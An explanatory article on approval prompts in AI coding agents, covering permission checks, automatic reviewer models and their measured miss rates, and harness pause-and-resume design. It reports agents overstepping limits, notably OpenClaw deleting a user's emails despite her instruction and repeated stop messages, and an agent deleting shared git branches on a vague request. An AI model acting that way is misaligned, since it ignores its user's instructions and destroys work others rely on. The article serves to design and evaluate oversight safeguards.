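# Approval prompts in terminal and editor AI agents: pausing a running session, answering by keyboard, and quitting safely

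## How an agent session runs and where an approval prompt stops it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Programmers run agents in a terminal (a text window for typing commands) or a code editor, where the agent can read and change files and run commands on the user's machine. An approval prompt is a question that appears during a session when the agent proposes an action. The software then waits for a person to allow or refuse it. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation for Claude Code, its terminal agent, includes a sample prompt that shows the command `npm test`, the description "Run the test suite", the line "This command requires approval" and a short list of answers.

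A separate program, called the harness, shows the model's output, carries out its actions and enforces permissions, so the model runs no commands itself. In Anthropic's words, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

### From message to tool call

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal agent. When the user types a message, the harness adds it to a longer text containing general instructions, a list of available tools and facts such as the current folder, then sends it all to the model. The reply comes back as a series of small events. Some carry a few letters each, which the harness displays immediately; this is called streaming. Others carry a finished item that the harness must handle.

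One such item is the tool call, a structured request to perform a single action. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a file called README.md. The model's reply contains a call that specifies the tool (`shell`), the command (`cat README.md`, which prints the file), the folder to run it in and an identification code. The call is only data, so nothing happens on the computer until the harness runs the command. The harness then labels the output with the same code and sends the extended conversation back to the model, whose next reply may contain another call. The cycle ends when a reply contains a message to the user and no tool call.

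Everything the agent does between the user's message and that closing message is one turn, and Bolin notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The definition differs between products. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code's loop, counts every round trip between model and tools as a turn. In its example, a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again, then reports. That is four turns by Anthropic's count and one by Bolin's. If a developer set Anthropic's limit to two turns, expecting two exchanges with the user, the agent in this example would stop before editing anything.

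### The harness holds the call

An approval prompt comes between a tool call and its result. The harness holds the call, shows the question and waits, indefinitely if necessary. Bolin explains that Codex sends the full conversation with each request and does not rely on the server to store earlier requests. Once a reply is complete, therefore, there is no half-finished model process that could continue on its own. If the user allows the call, the harness runs it and returns the output. If the user refuses, the harness can return a refusal instead of the output. Anthropic reports that the model then typically tries another approach or tells the user that it could not proceed.

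Harnesses also give the model written instructions about permissions, but they enforce those permissions separately. Codex puts a message into each conversation that lists the folders it may write to and explains when to ask the user about a shell command. That message influences what the model requests. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the enforcement as a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around what the agent can touch, and an approval policy that determines when Codex must stop and ask. Anthropic makes the same division for Claude Code. Instructions in the user's message or in CLAUDE.md (a file of standing notes for the agent) shape what the model attempts but don't change what Claude Code permits.

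A harness can hold back only the calls that pass through it. Many agents get extra tools from MCP servers, separate programs that offer their functions through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox does not cover those tools, whose makers have to supply their own guardrails. The local harness cannot hold a call for approval when the model's provider runs the tool on its own machines while still generating the reply. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, the guide to approvals in the Inspect evaluation framework, when an approval policy is active Inspect raises an error instead of passing the provider an MCP server whose tools would run this way. That seems the right choice for anyone building an approval prompt, because a user who has switched approvals on will assume that they cover everything.

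### The inbox that an instruction did not protect

In February 2026 Summer Yue, whose title at Meta Fortune (2026) gives as director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", set the agent OpenClaw to work on her email. By her account, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting messages anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts from X on 23 February and a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to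 her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of messages.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with this case, citing a Fast Company article, and concludes that a natural-language instruction "is not necessarily an enforced authorization boundary". Yan repeats the wording "confirm before acting", Yue's summary of her instruction in her first post. The longer wording comes from her follow-up.

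Yue blamed compaction. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once, and when a conversation approaches that limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Yue wrote that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which removed the instruction. This is plausible, since Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that compaction in Claude Code may also drop detailed instructions from early in a conversation. But the diagnosis is Yue's own, and it can hardly explain why her stop messages failed, since she sent them while the deletions were already under way.

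The more general explanation, which holds with or without compaction, is that her instruction and her stop messages were both text for a model to read. As far as her posts show, no program checked a proposed deletion before it reached the mailbox. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call, but a correction typed during the work waits until the current calls have finished.

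An instruction in the conversation can be partly enforced if a separate checker reads it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions and allows or blocks them in the user's place. Anthropic explains that if the user has written "don't push", this reviewer blocks pushes it would otherwise allow. But Claude Code does not store the instruction as a rule. The reviewer rereads it from the conversation at each check, so compaction can remove it, which is the failure Yue described. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which the harness applies whatever the conversation contains.

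### Where the prompts appear

Claude Code, Codex CLI, and the open-source agents OpenCode and Aider run in the terminal. Codex CLI takes over the full terminal window, and the user approves or rejects steps inside the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* in May 2026. Microsoft's VS Code can host Claude Code and Codex as extensions, and Cursor is an editor with a built-in agent. How often an approval prompt appears depends on the permission mode. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive sessions in auto mode, so a new user may work for some time before seeing a prompt.

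Other editors connect to agents through the Agent Client Protocol, a common format for messages between the two. The protocol's *Tool Calls* uses "Agent" for the program that executes what the language model requests (the harness) and "Client" for the editor. Before executing a call, the agent program may send the editor a permission request, which the editor shows to the user. The specification allows this request but doesn't require it, so an editor's approval prompt protects the user only if the agent program sends the request.

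Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, is instead meant for researchers who test models. With the option `--approval human`, it asks an operator at the terminal to approve each tool call, reject it or end that part of the test. Inspect can also test an agent that runs its own loop and tools. In that case, according to UK AISI, Inspect reviews the model's reply before passing it to the agent, so the agent never receives a rejected call.

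### Four calls for one vague request

Suppose a user types "clean up old branches" and the agent replies with four tool calls. The request concerns git, the program most software teams use to keep the history of their code. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a branch is a named line of commits. Each developer has a full copy of the project, and the team shares another on a server, which git calls `origin` by convention.

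| Call | What it does | How to undo it | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: `git fetch --prune` | Downloads new commits from the server and removes the user's local markers for branches that no longer exist there | Little to undo: the branches behind the removed markers had already gone from the server | None |
| B: `git branch -d old-login` | Deletes the branch `old-login` from the user's own copy | Recreate the branch from the commit identifier that git prints when deleting it | None |
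| C: `git push origin --delete old-login` | Deletes `old-login` from the server | Push the branch again from a copy that still has its commits | The whole team loses the shared branch |
| D: `npm test` | Runs whatever script the project has listed as its tests | Depends on the script; usually nothing to undo | Usually none, unless the tests reach a shared database or service |

B and C look alike on the screen, and together they do more damage than either does alone. The lowercase `-d` in B makes git refuse to delete a branch whose commits might be lost. But if the branch is set to track a branch on the server, git checks against that one. B therefore succeeds when the work is on the server, even if nobody has merged it into the main line of the project, though git prints a warning. Then C deletes the server's copy. The commits remain in the user's repository without a branch name, where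 git's routine housekeeping will eventually discard them, and in any copies colleagues have on their own machines. A user who weighs each prompt separately could approve both without noticing that C removes the copy that made B safe.

The harness can't help the user recover from C either. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so that the user can restore the earlier version, but Anthropic states explicitly that these snapshots cannot reverse actions on remote systems.

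The example is a smaller, invented version of a real event. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from an internal log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match names and issued a delete. Anthropic says its automatic reviewer should block this because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. "Irreversible" is a little strong for git, since the table lists ways to recover a deleted branch, but these work only if somebody notices in time and still has the commits.

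Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent understands the goal, is trying to help, and takes a step the user would not have approved. A more general word is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. The instructions for Anthropic's reviewer treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Read literally, that rule also covers D, since nobody asked for tests, though most developers would not mind D. C is the call that a prompt has to stop, and the user has to pick it out from three others that are harmless or easy to repair.

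A single reply can contain all four calls. Anthropic notes that its harness runs shell commands one after another because they may change things that later commands depend on. The harness can therefore stop before each one. While the user reads the prompt for A, the other three calls are pending, which means the model has proposed them but they have been neither run nor refused.

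## Deciding which actions should ask a person

A harness could ask the user about all four calls in the branch example, or about none of them. OpenAI, describing how it runs Codex internally, says that low-risk everyday actions should be frictionless and that higher-risk actions should stop for review. But the harness has to sort the calls before anyone has read them. Claude Code and Codex both run each call through a series of checks and ask a person only if the earlier checks haven't decided it.

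### The order of the checks

Agents check rules written by the user or an administrator early in the decision. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks matching calls, an ask rule forces a prompt and an allow rule lets matching calls run. Anthropic specifies that Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. A user might have an ask rule for every `git push` and an allow rule for pushes to `origin`. Call C, `git push origin --delete old-login`, matches both, so Claude Code asks. Docker's agent would run it, because it checks allow rules before ask rules, according to Docker's *Permissions*. Someone who moves rules from one product to the other could lose a prompt without noticing.

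Users can also install hooks, which are small programs that run before a tool call. According to Anthropic's Agent SDK documentation, hooks run before the rules and can deny a call. The deny and ask rules still apply when a hook returns "allow", so a faulty hook can't allow a call that a deny rule blocks.

Allow rules are easy to write too broadly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active terminal users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, often one that covered a whole interpreter such as Python. Because an interpreter can run any program, such a rule approves nearly everything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on and keeps narrow ones such as `npm test`. But Anthropic doesn't list rules like `git push *` among the kinds it suspends, so under the documented order of checks, a push that matches this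 rule would run in auto mode without review.

If no rule decides, the harness checks what the action can affect. Claude Code runs read-only commands such as `ls` without asking. In auto mode it also edits files in the working folder without asking, except protected ones such as those in `.git` and the user's shell configuration files. Codex relies more on its sandbox, which by default lets commands write in the project folder and gives them no network access. A command that can work within those limits runs immediately, but the agent has to request permission for one that needs more. *Codex Source Dive (V)*, a developer's reading of the source code, also describes an "exec policy" that classifies each command before the approval policy and the sandbox apply.

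Whatever is still undecided goes to a reviewer, which is the user or a second model depending on the mode.

### The current modes

Claude Code has two main modes. In Manual mode, the user answers prompts for most file edits, shell commands and network access. In auto mode, the second model makes these decisions. Auto mode is now the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. According to Anthropic, sessions still start in Manual mode if the chosen model doesn't support auto mode, an administrator has turned it off, or the organization uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. A project's own settings files can't turn auto mode on, which is sensible because a stranger may have written them.

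The `acceptEdits` mode lets the agent edit files and run common file commands, including `rm`, within the working folder. `dontAsk` blocks every call that would otherwise trigger a prompt, so an unattended job never waits for an answer. `bypassPermissions` skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated environment such as a container.

OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), as of September 2026, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In that mode, Codex works freely within the project folder and asks the user before using the internet or going beyond the folder. Auto-review keeps the same sandbox but sends those requests to a reviewing model. Full access removes both the sandbox and the prompts. In the desktop app, users have to enable Auto-review or Full access in the settings before either appears in the menu. In the terminal, *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), released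 on 7 August, reports a new flag, `--approve-for-me`, which hands approvals to the reviewing model without users having to edit the configuration file.

The table applies each product's documented defaults to the four calls, assuming that the user has added no rules.

| Call | Claude Code, Manual | Claude Code, auto | Codex, Ask for approval | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `git fetch --prune` | Prompt | Model reviews, probably allows | Prompt | Model reviews |
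| B: `git branch -d old-login` | Prompt | Model reviews, could go either way | Prompt | Model reviews |
| C: `git push origin --delete old-login` | Prompt | Model reviews, should block | Prompt | Model reviews |
| D: `npm test` | Prompt | Model reviews, probably allows | Runs in the sandbox | Runs in the sandbox |

Codex prompts for B, even though B's effects stay on the user's machine, because Git keeps its branches in the `.git` folder, which OpenAI makes read-only inside the sandbox. The sandbox sorts calls by what they touch, which is only a rough guide to how much harm they can do. The user doesn't have to approve the test run but still gets three prompts, only one of which matters.

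In auto mode, two of Anthropic's defaults conflict on C. The reviewer normally allows pushes to any branch of the current repository, and C is technically a push. But the reviewer also blocks the deletion of a lasting resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to judge an action by its real effect, and in Anthropic's branch-deletion example, the reviewer blocks the deletion. It might block B for the same reason, since "clean up old branches" doesn't name `old-login` either.

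Anthropic lets the user clear many such blocks with a message that names the action and its details, in this case the branch and the server. That approval covers one action unless the user says otherwise. A team that wants a person to decide on every push can add an ask rule, which still prompts in auto mode.

### Prompts that remain under an automatic reviewer

Some actions need a person's approval, whatever the reviewing model would decide. In auto mode, Claude Code still prompts for reads from a network path, for the first read outside the working folders, and for tools whose makers have marked them as needing the user's answer. It also checks for `rm` commands aimed at what Anthropic calls critical paths, such as the root of the disk, the home folder or the working folder. No allow rule can approve a removal that this check recognizes. Even `bypassPermissions` keeps the prompt unless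 the user deliberately turns it off.

Since version 2.1.281, Claude Code has put a two-minute countdown on the prompt for a critical removal in an auto mode terminal session. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the command and the agent carries on with something else, so the session doesn't sit idle. Other builders could use the same countdown for any action that an agent can do without.

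Codex always requires approval for a tool from an outside server if the tool is labelled destructive. That protection depends on the tool's maker labelling it correctly, and under Auto-review the reviewing model can give the approval instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives one clear exception, in which the agent's request to operate another application through the Computer Use feature still goes to the user.

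Claude Code and Codex also return control to the user after repeated refusals. If Claude Code's reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and normal prompts resume until the user approves the blocked action. Codex interrupts the whole turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Claude Code's approach seems easier on the user, who gets a specific question to answer and doesn't have to work out why the agent stopped.

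### What the reviewing models caught and missed

The two reviewers receive different evidence. When Claude Code sends its own review requests, it includes the user's messages, the project's standing notes and most of the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's prose and the results of earlier calls, so that neither a persuasive explanation nor hostile text in a file can influence the decision. With both included, the reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. Codex's reviewer receives the agent's visible updates and relevant results, and can run its own read-only checks. For C, it could check whether anybody had merged the branch, which Claude Code's reviewer can't determine from the messages and commands alone.

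Anthropic first tested its reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic then tested it on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The reviewer missed 17% of these. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to the action.

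The reviewer's design explains part of that result. A fast filter checks each action, and a slower check is run only on the actions the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Adding the slower check removed most of the false alarms but increased the number of dangerous actions let through.

The 17% miss rate is about nine misses in only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic had also tuned the fast filter on these cases, so the miss rate on new ones could be higher.

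OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual approval mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Auto-review therefore reduced the interruptions from 720 to three in this snapshot, though the figures don't establish that all 713 approvals were right.

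Trębacz and colleagues tested safety on synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's real traffic. Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. This rate isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 83%, because synthetic cases may be easier or harder than real ones.

In August 2026 Anthropic added a comparison between auto mode and people. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The human figure is probably too low for careful professionals, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer at work, but the gap is still very large.

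Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own modes and may have used them for different work.

Both companies say their systems have limits. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In its August article, it claimed that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, but that comparison concerns typical users. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. It also never examines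 actions that stay inside the sandbox, where an agent can still overwrite a day's uncommitted work.

### Prompts and misses in 10,000 actions

How much these rates matter depends on how often an agent attempts something dangerous, which the published figures don't show. Of OpenAI's 10,000 actions, 720 cross the sandbox boundary. If ten of those were dangerous, the expected number of dangerous actions that run would be ten times the share that the reviewer misses.

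| Arrangement | Prompts | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 10 |
| A person reviews at the boundary and catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | 720 | 8.6 |
| A careful person reviews at the boundary and catches 95% (an assumed rate) | 720 | 0.5 |
| Codex Auto-review catches 90.3% | About 7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Code auto mode catches 83% | Few, mostly after repeated blocks | 1.7 |
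| The same auto mode reviewer, but the careful person decides on every block | 48 | 2.1 |

The figure of seven prompts for Auto-review is based on the assumptions that it wrongly denies 0.9% of harmless requests, in line with OpenAI's tests, and that three in seven denials lead to a question to the user, as in the snapshot. The 48 blocks in the last row are about 40 false alarms (0.4% of the harmless actions) and eight correct blocks. The rates come from different tests, so the table shows how the arrangements behave but shouldn't be used to rank the products.

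The careful person does best but has to answer 720 prompts, only one in 72 of which is for a dangerous action. Anyone who catches fewer than 83% of the dangerous actions does worse than either reviewing model. About one in six of the 48 blocked actions is dangerous, so each of those prompts deserves far more attention. If just one of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, though, only about one block in 50 would be correct, even with the same reviewer and error rates.

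The setup in the last row lets slightly more through than the reviewing model does alone. A person who sees only the blocked actions can rescue harmless ones and can mistakenly approve dangerous ones, but never sees the dangerous actions that the model allowed. To catch more of those, the harness has to send some kinds of action to the person regardless of the model's decision, as with an ask rule for pushes or a fixed prompt for critical removals. This works best for kinds of action that are rare and hard to undo, because each kind added also brings prompts for harmless cases.

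In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that people remain indispensable. Of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026, 15 asked for approval during a session and, by their count, none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That last count is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's auto mode and with Auto-review, which OpenAI released the same month.

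One of their arguments still applies to the newer products: some decisions depend on information missing from the conversation, which a better model can't supply. In the branch example, only the user knows whether the request included the server, and the agent could have asked before it proposed any deletion.

### Approving a plan or checking along the way

Plan mode moves the question to the start of the task. In Claude Code, the agent reads files and writes a plan, and it can't edit the source until the user approves. For the branch request, a plan might list the local branches to delete and state that the shared copies will stay. The user would then see B and C together and could strike out C before the agent issued a tool call for either. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* similarly recommends planning first when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe.

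When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, they also choose the mode for the work that follows. They can approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or send the agent back to planning. Later calls go through the chosen mode's ordinary checks, so actions that aren't in the plan can still run. During planning, if bypass permissions are available in an interactive terminal session, Claude Code doesn't enforce the block on edits, and the agent only has an instruction not to make them.

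People seem to read plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. It attributes the difference to closer scrutiny, which is probably part of the explanation. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a revision, and nobody has shown that the rejected plans were dangerous. A plan also can't include what the agent discovers later, such as a colleague's unfinished work on a branch.

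Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the final result looked wrong, most went back through the steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. Frequent checks shorten that search but also take time, so the researchers use a model to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

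Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = c + P · R(j) + Σ Q(m) · [D(m) + F(m) + R(m − 1)]

Here c is the time for the check, P is the probability that all the steps since i are right, and R(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. The sum covers every step m where the first error might have occurred, and Q(m) is the probability that it occurred there. D(m) is the time to search as far as step m, and F(m) is the time to correct the error and redo the work up to j. If each step succeeds with probability p, then P is p raised to the power j − i.

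A program can find the best schedule of checks by working backwards from the end, where there is always a final check. In a five-step example, Zhou and colleagues gave the first two steps a success rate of 70% and the later ones 85% to 90%. Once the user has verified step 1, the best schedule checks after steps 2, 3 and 5, so the two least reliable steps each get their own check and the more reliable steps 4 and 5 share one.

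The main experiment compared this schedule with a single check at the end. Each of the 48 participants supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the schedule and 265 with the final check, a saving of 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred the schedule. The schedule cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but tasks with a late error took 4.5% longer.

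These results support asking early in a long task, when a misunderstanding can affect the most remaining work. They don't show that scheduled checks beat approval of every step, which the experiment didn't test. The simulated agents were also unreliable. With 87.5% accuracy per step, an agent has only a 34% chance of finishing an eight-step shopping task without an error. Under the model, a more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

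The larger difficulty in applying the study to approval prompts is that its participants checked work the agent had already done. Checking afterwards suits edits to files under version control, because the user can restore the old version and lose only time, but in C, colleagues may lose a shared branch before the next scheduled check. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time, and suggest that future work consider mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For the branch request, a harness could let the user inspect the local deletion and the test results afterwards, but it would have to stop and ask before the push.

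## Pausing a streaming session and resuming it

Suppose the rules have sent call C, `git push origin --delete old-login`, to the user for approval. The harness must hold the push, get an answer and resume from the same point. In two Codex bugs from early 2026, the policy correctly decided to ask, but the program then attached the answer to the wrong thing.

### From the last character to the result

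The arguments of a tool call stream in pieces, like the rest of the model's reply. The harness can't act on a partial call, because the beginning of a command is often a valid command itself. For example, `git push origin --delete old-login` deletes the branch `old-login`, but its beginning could be read as `git push origin`, which uploads commits, or `git push origin --delete old`, which deletes a branch called `old`. So the harness collects the pieces until an event marks the call as complete, then parses the arguments and checks them against the rules. In the Agent Client Protocol, a call has the status `pending` both while its input is streaming and while it awaits approval.

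If the rules require a prompt, the harness suspends the call. In the code from OpenAI's fix #11162, an early 2026 change to Codex, the harness creates a one-use channel for the answer and stores it in a table of pending approvals under the call's identifier. It then sends the question to the interface, while the task that would run the command waits on the channel. Storing the channel first ensures that even a very fast answer has a table entry to match. If something aborts the task while it waits, the task receives the default answer, a denial.

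The interface shows the prompt and returns the user's choice with the identifier. Codex looks up the identifier, removes its entry so that a second answer to the same prompt can't approve anything, and passes the decision into the channel, which wakes the waiting task. Codex then runs or skips the command and sends the output or refusal back to the model. Unless the harness adds a note, the model receives the same conversation whether the user took two seconds or two days to answer.

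### Interrupting the text or letting it finish

An approval prompt can be ready before the text leading up to it has appeared on screen. Codex normally displays streamed text at one line every 50 milliseconds and speeds up if a backlog builds, according to OpenAI's *TUI Stream Chunking* (2026). OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, a third-party reading of several agents' source code as of April 2026, reports that if an approval request arrives while the terminal is still streaming, Codex holds the request and draws the prompt afterwards.

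For C, waiting seems clearly better. The model often explains a call just before making it, and twelve lines of explanation take 0.6 seconds to appear at the normal rate, much less time than anyone needs to read the command properly. A prompt that interrupted the text would leave half a sentence above it and might register a keypress the user meant for something else.

Interrupting can make sense when a reply is long and contains several calls, since the user could approve or reject call A while the model was still writing the others. But the user would then be answering before C existed, and couldn't weigh B and C together. The main risk of waiting is an I/O failure. If the connection stalls mid-reply, a prompt that waits for the end of the text might never appear, so the delay needs a limit.

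### Waiting in memory or in a saved state

According to OpenOxide, an OpenCode tool that needs permission creates a promise, a placeholder for a value that will arrive later. OpenCode adds the promise to a list of pending requests and notifies its interface, a separate program that posts the answer back over HTTP. The tool stays suspended until the answer resolves the promise, with no timeout.

Codex's channel works much the same way. Both designs are simple, but the wait exists only inside a running process. If the process crashes, the promise or channel disappears, and a restarted harness has to treat the call as unapproved. Likewise, since OpenAI's change #17430 in April 2026, closing the terminal window during a prompt shuts Codex down normally and cancels pending approvals.

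A session that waits indefinitely for an approval can also look like it has crashed. If a Codex thread appears stuck, OpenAI's *Troubleshooting* recommends first checking whether it is waiting for an approval.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the approvals guide for its Agents SDK (a library for building agents), describes a design in which no process has to keep running while waiting for approval. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or only for certain arguments. When the model calls that tool, the library records an approval request instead of running the tool. The streamed run then ends and returns all pending requests in a list called `interruptions`. The application asks the user, marks each request as approved or rejected in the run's state, and resumes the run from that state.

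Between those steps, the application can save the state to a file or database and shut down. The user can answer the next morning, and a different process can resume the run. The saved state includes the application's own context, so OpenAI warns developers to keep secrets out of it. It also includes any "always approve" answers, which still apply after the restart. If the developer has changed the agent or upgraded the library in the meantime, the saved state may be incompatible with the code. OpenAI recommends saving a version number with the state and keeping both versions of the library installed, so that each run resumes under the matching version.

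An in-memory wait is enough for a terminal session with the user at the keyboard. Saving the state is worth the extra work when an answer may take hours or come from somebody who didn't start the session.

### The request that an editor receives

When the agent runs behind an editor, the question has to pass between two programs. The Agent Client Protocol uses JSON-RPC, a convention in which each request has a number and the reply repeats it. In version 2 of the protocol, the question about C and a refusal could look like this, without the routine field that names the JSON-RPC version:

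```json
{"id": 12, "method": "session/request_permission",
 "params": {
   "sessionId": "s1",
   "title": "Delete a branch on the server?",
   "subject": {"type": "command",
               "command": "git push origin --delete old-login",
               "cwd": "/home/ana/shop",
               "toolCallId": "call-C"},
   "options": [
     {"optionId": "yes", "name": "Delete it", "kind": "allow_once"},
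     {"optionId": "no", "name": "Keep it", "kind": "reject_once"}]}}

{"id": 12, "result": {"outcome": {"outcome": "selected", "optionId": "no"}}}
```

The number 12 matches the reply to the question. The `toolCallId` only links the question to a call that the editor may already be displaying. If the user chooses "Delete it", the Agent Client Protocol specifies that the agent program, not the editor, runs the command.

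Version 1 sends the tool call and the options, but no separate title or command for the prompt. The project expects programs that support only version 1 to remain common for some time, and as of November 2026 it had not yet released the version 2 schema. Anyone who builds an editor prompt now needs to handle both versions.

In version 2, the agent program should report `requires_action` when all of its main work is waiting for the user, according to the Agent Client Protocol's *Prompt lifecycle*. The state stays `running` while any of that work can still proceed, even if a permission request is open. An editor that shows prompts only in the `requires_action` state would therefore hide some of them.

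All this depends on the agent program sending the request. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *ACP: permission rejection not reported to client*, a user posted code to reproduce a failure in Cursor's agent. According to the reply, the agent never sent the editor a permission request, and when it rejected a call internally, it reported the call as `completed`, although the protocol requires `cancelled` or `failed`. With C, a user who saw `completed` would think the shared branch was gone when it was still there.

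Several things can go wrong with the answer itself, and in each case the call should stay unapproved. The protocol's version 2 and the Codex code cover these:

| What happens | What the program does | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The reply names an option that the prompt didn't offer | Treats the call as not approved | Agent Client Protocol |
| The reply has an outcome type that the agent program doesn't know | Does not count it as approval | Agent Client Protocol |
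| The user dismisses the prompt without choosing | Does not run the call | Agent Client Protocol |
| The editor returns an error to a question about a file edit | Records a denial | Codex |
| The reply has an identifier with no pending entry | Logs a warning and approves nothing | Codex |
| The reply arrives after the work has ended | Ignores it | Agent Client Protocol |

### Several calls in one response

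Codex can start several calls from one reply in parallel, and each may need its own answer. Before fix #11162, Codex treated one approved command as approval for every request in the turn, because it filed pending approvals under the turn's identifier, which all the requests shared. If A and C had been waiting together, approving the harmless fetch would also have approved the deletion. *Add call_id to patch approvals and elicitations* (Peal, 2025) had already attached the call's identifier to questions about file edits the July before the fix. The fix made Codex use the call's identifier for the answer too.

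Products also differ in how they collect answers to several requests. According to OpenOxide, Codex queues requests that arrive while a prompt is open and shows them one at a time. OpenAI's Agents SDK lets the user answer only some requests. The answered calls proceed, and the run pauses again for the rest. TanStack, another library for building AI applications, sends the answers together once every request has one, and the server checks the whole batch.

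If the harness runs B before it asks about C, the user can see git's warning that `old-login` is unmerged and still refuse C. If it asks about both at once, the user sees the two deletions side by side but has to decide before git prints anything.

Letting the user answer in any order can change what a command does. If C runs first, git also removes the user's local marker for the server's branch. B then has no server branch to compare against, so git compares `old-login` with the branch the user is on and refuses to delete unmerged work. Here the change happens to save the user's copy, but in general the model writes later calls to run after the earlier ones. It is probably best to list all pending calls, so the user sees C in advance, and then ask about and run them in the model's order.

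Some agents are designed to let one answer settle several prompts. According to OpenOxide, when a user answers "always", OpenCode rechecks the session's other pending requests and approves any that the new rule covers. This is convenient for a run of file edits. But if an ordinary push and then C were in the queue, and the user permanently allowed `git push *`, C would run without the user seeing its prompt. A harness could avoid this by applying the new rule only to later calls, or by first showing which waiting calls it would approve. Rejecting or cancelling can also clear the queue, though the effect varies by product.

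### An answer under the wrong identifier

A call's identifier does not always identify a single approval prompt, because one shell call can chain several commands, as in `git status && rg "TODO" src && make test`. In February 2026 OpenAI was preparing to use a modified version of the zsh shell that would let Codex check each command separately. One call could then produce several prompts, so OpenAI's change #12051 of 18 February added a second identifier, `approval_id`, to distinguish them.

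Two parts of Codex then used different identifiers for the same approval. The part that ran commands filed the pending approval under `approval_id` whenever a request had one, but the part that drew the prompt still stored the call's identifier and sent that back. When the user approved such a command, the answer matched no entry, so the task kept waiting.

With OpenAI's fix #12746, both halves use `approval_id` if there is one and the call's identifier otherwise. The fix also corrected Codex's record of unanswered prompts, so that Codex doesn't show an answered prompt again. The OpenAI commit log dates the fix to 24 February, six days after the new identifier was added.

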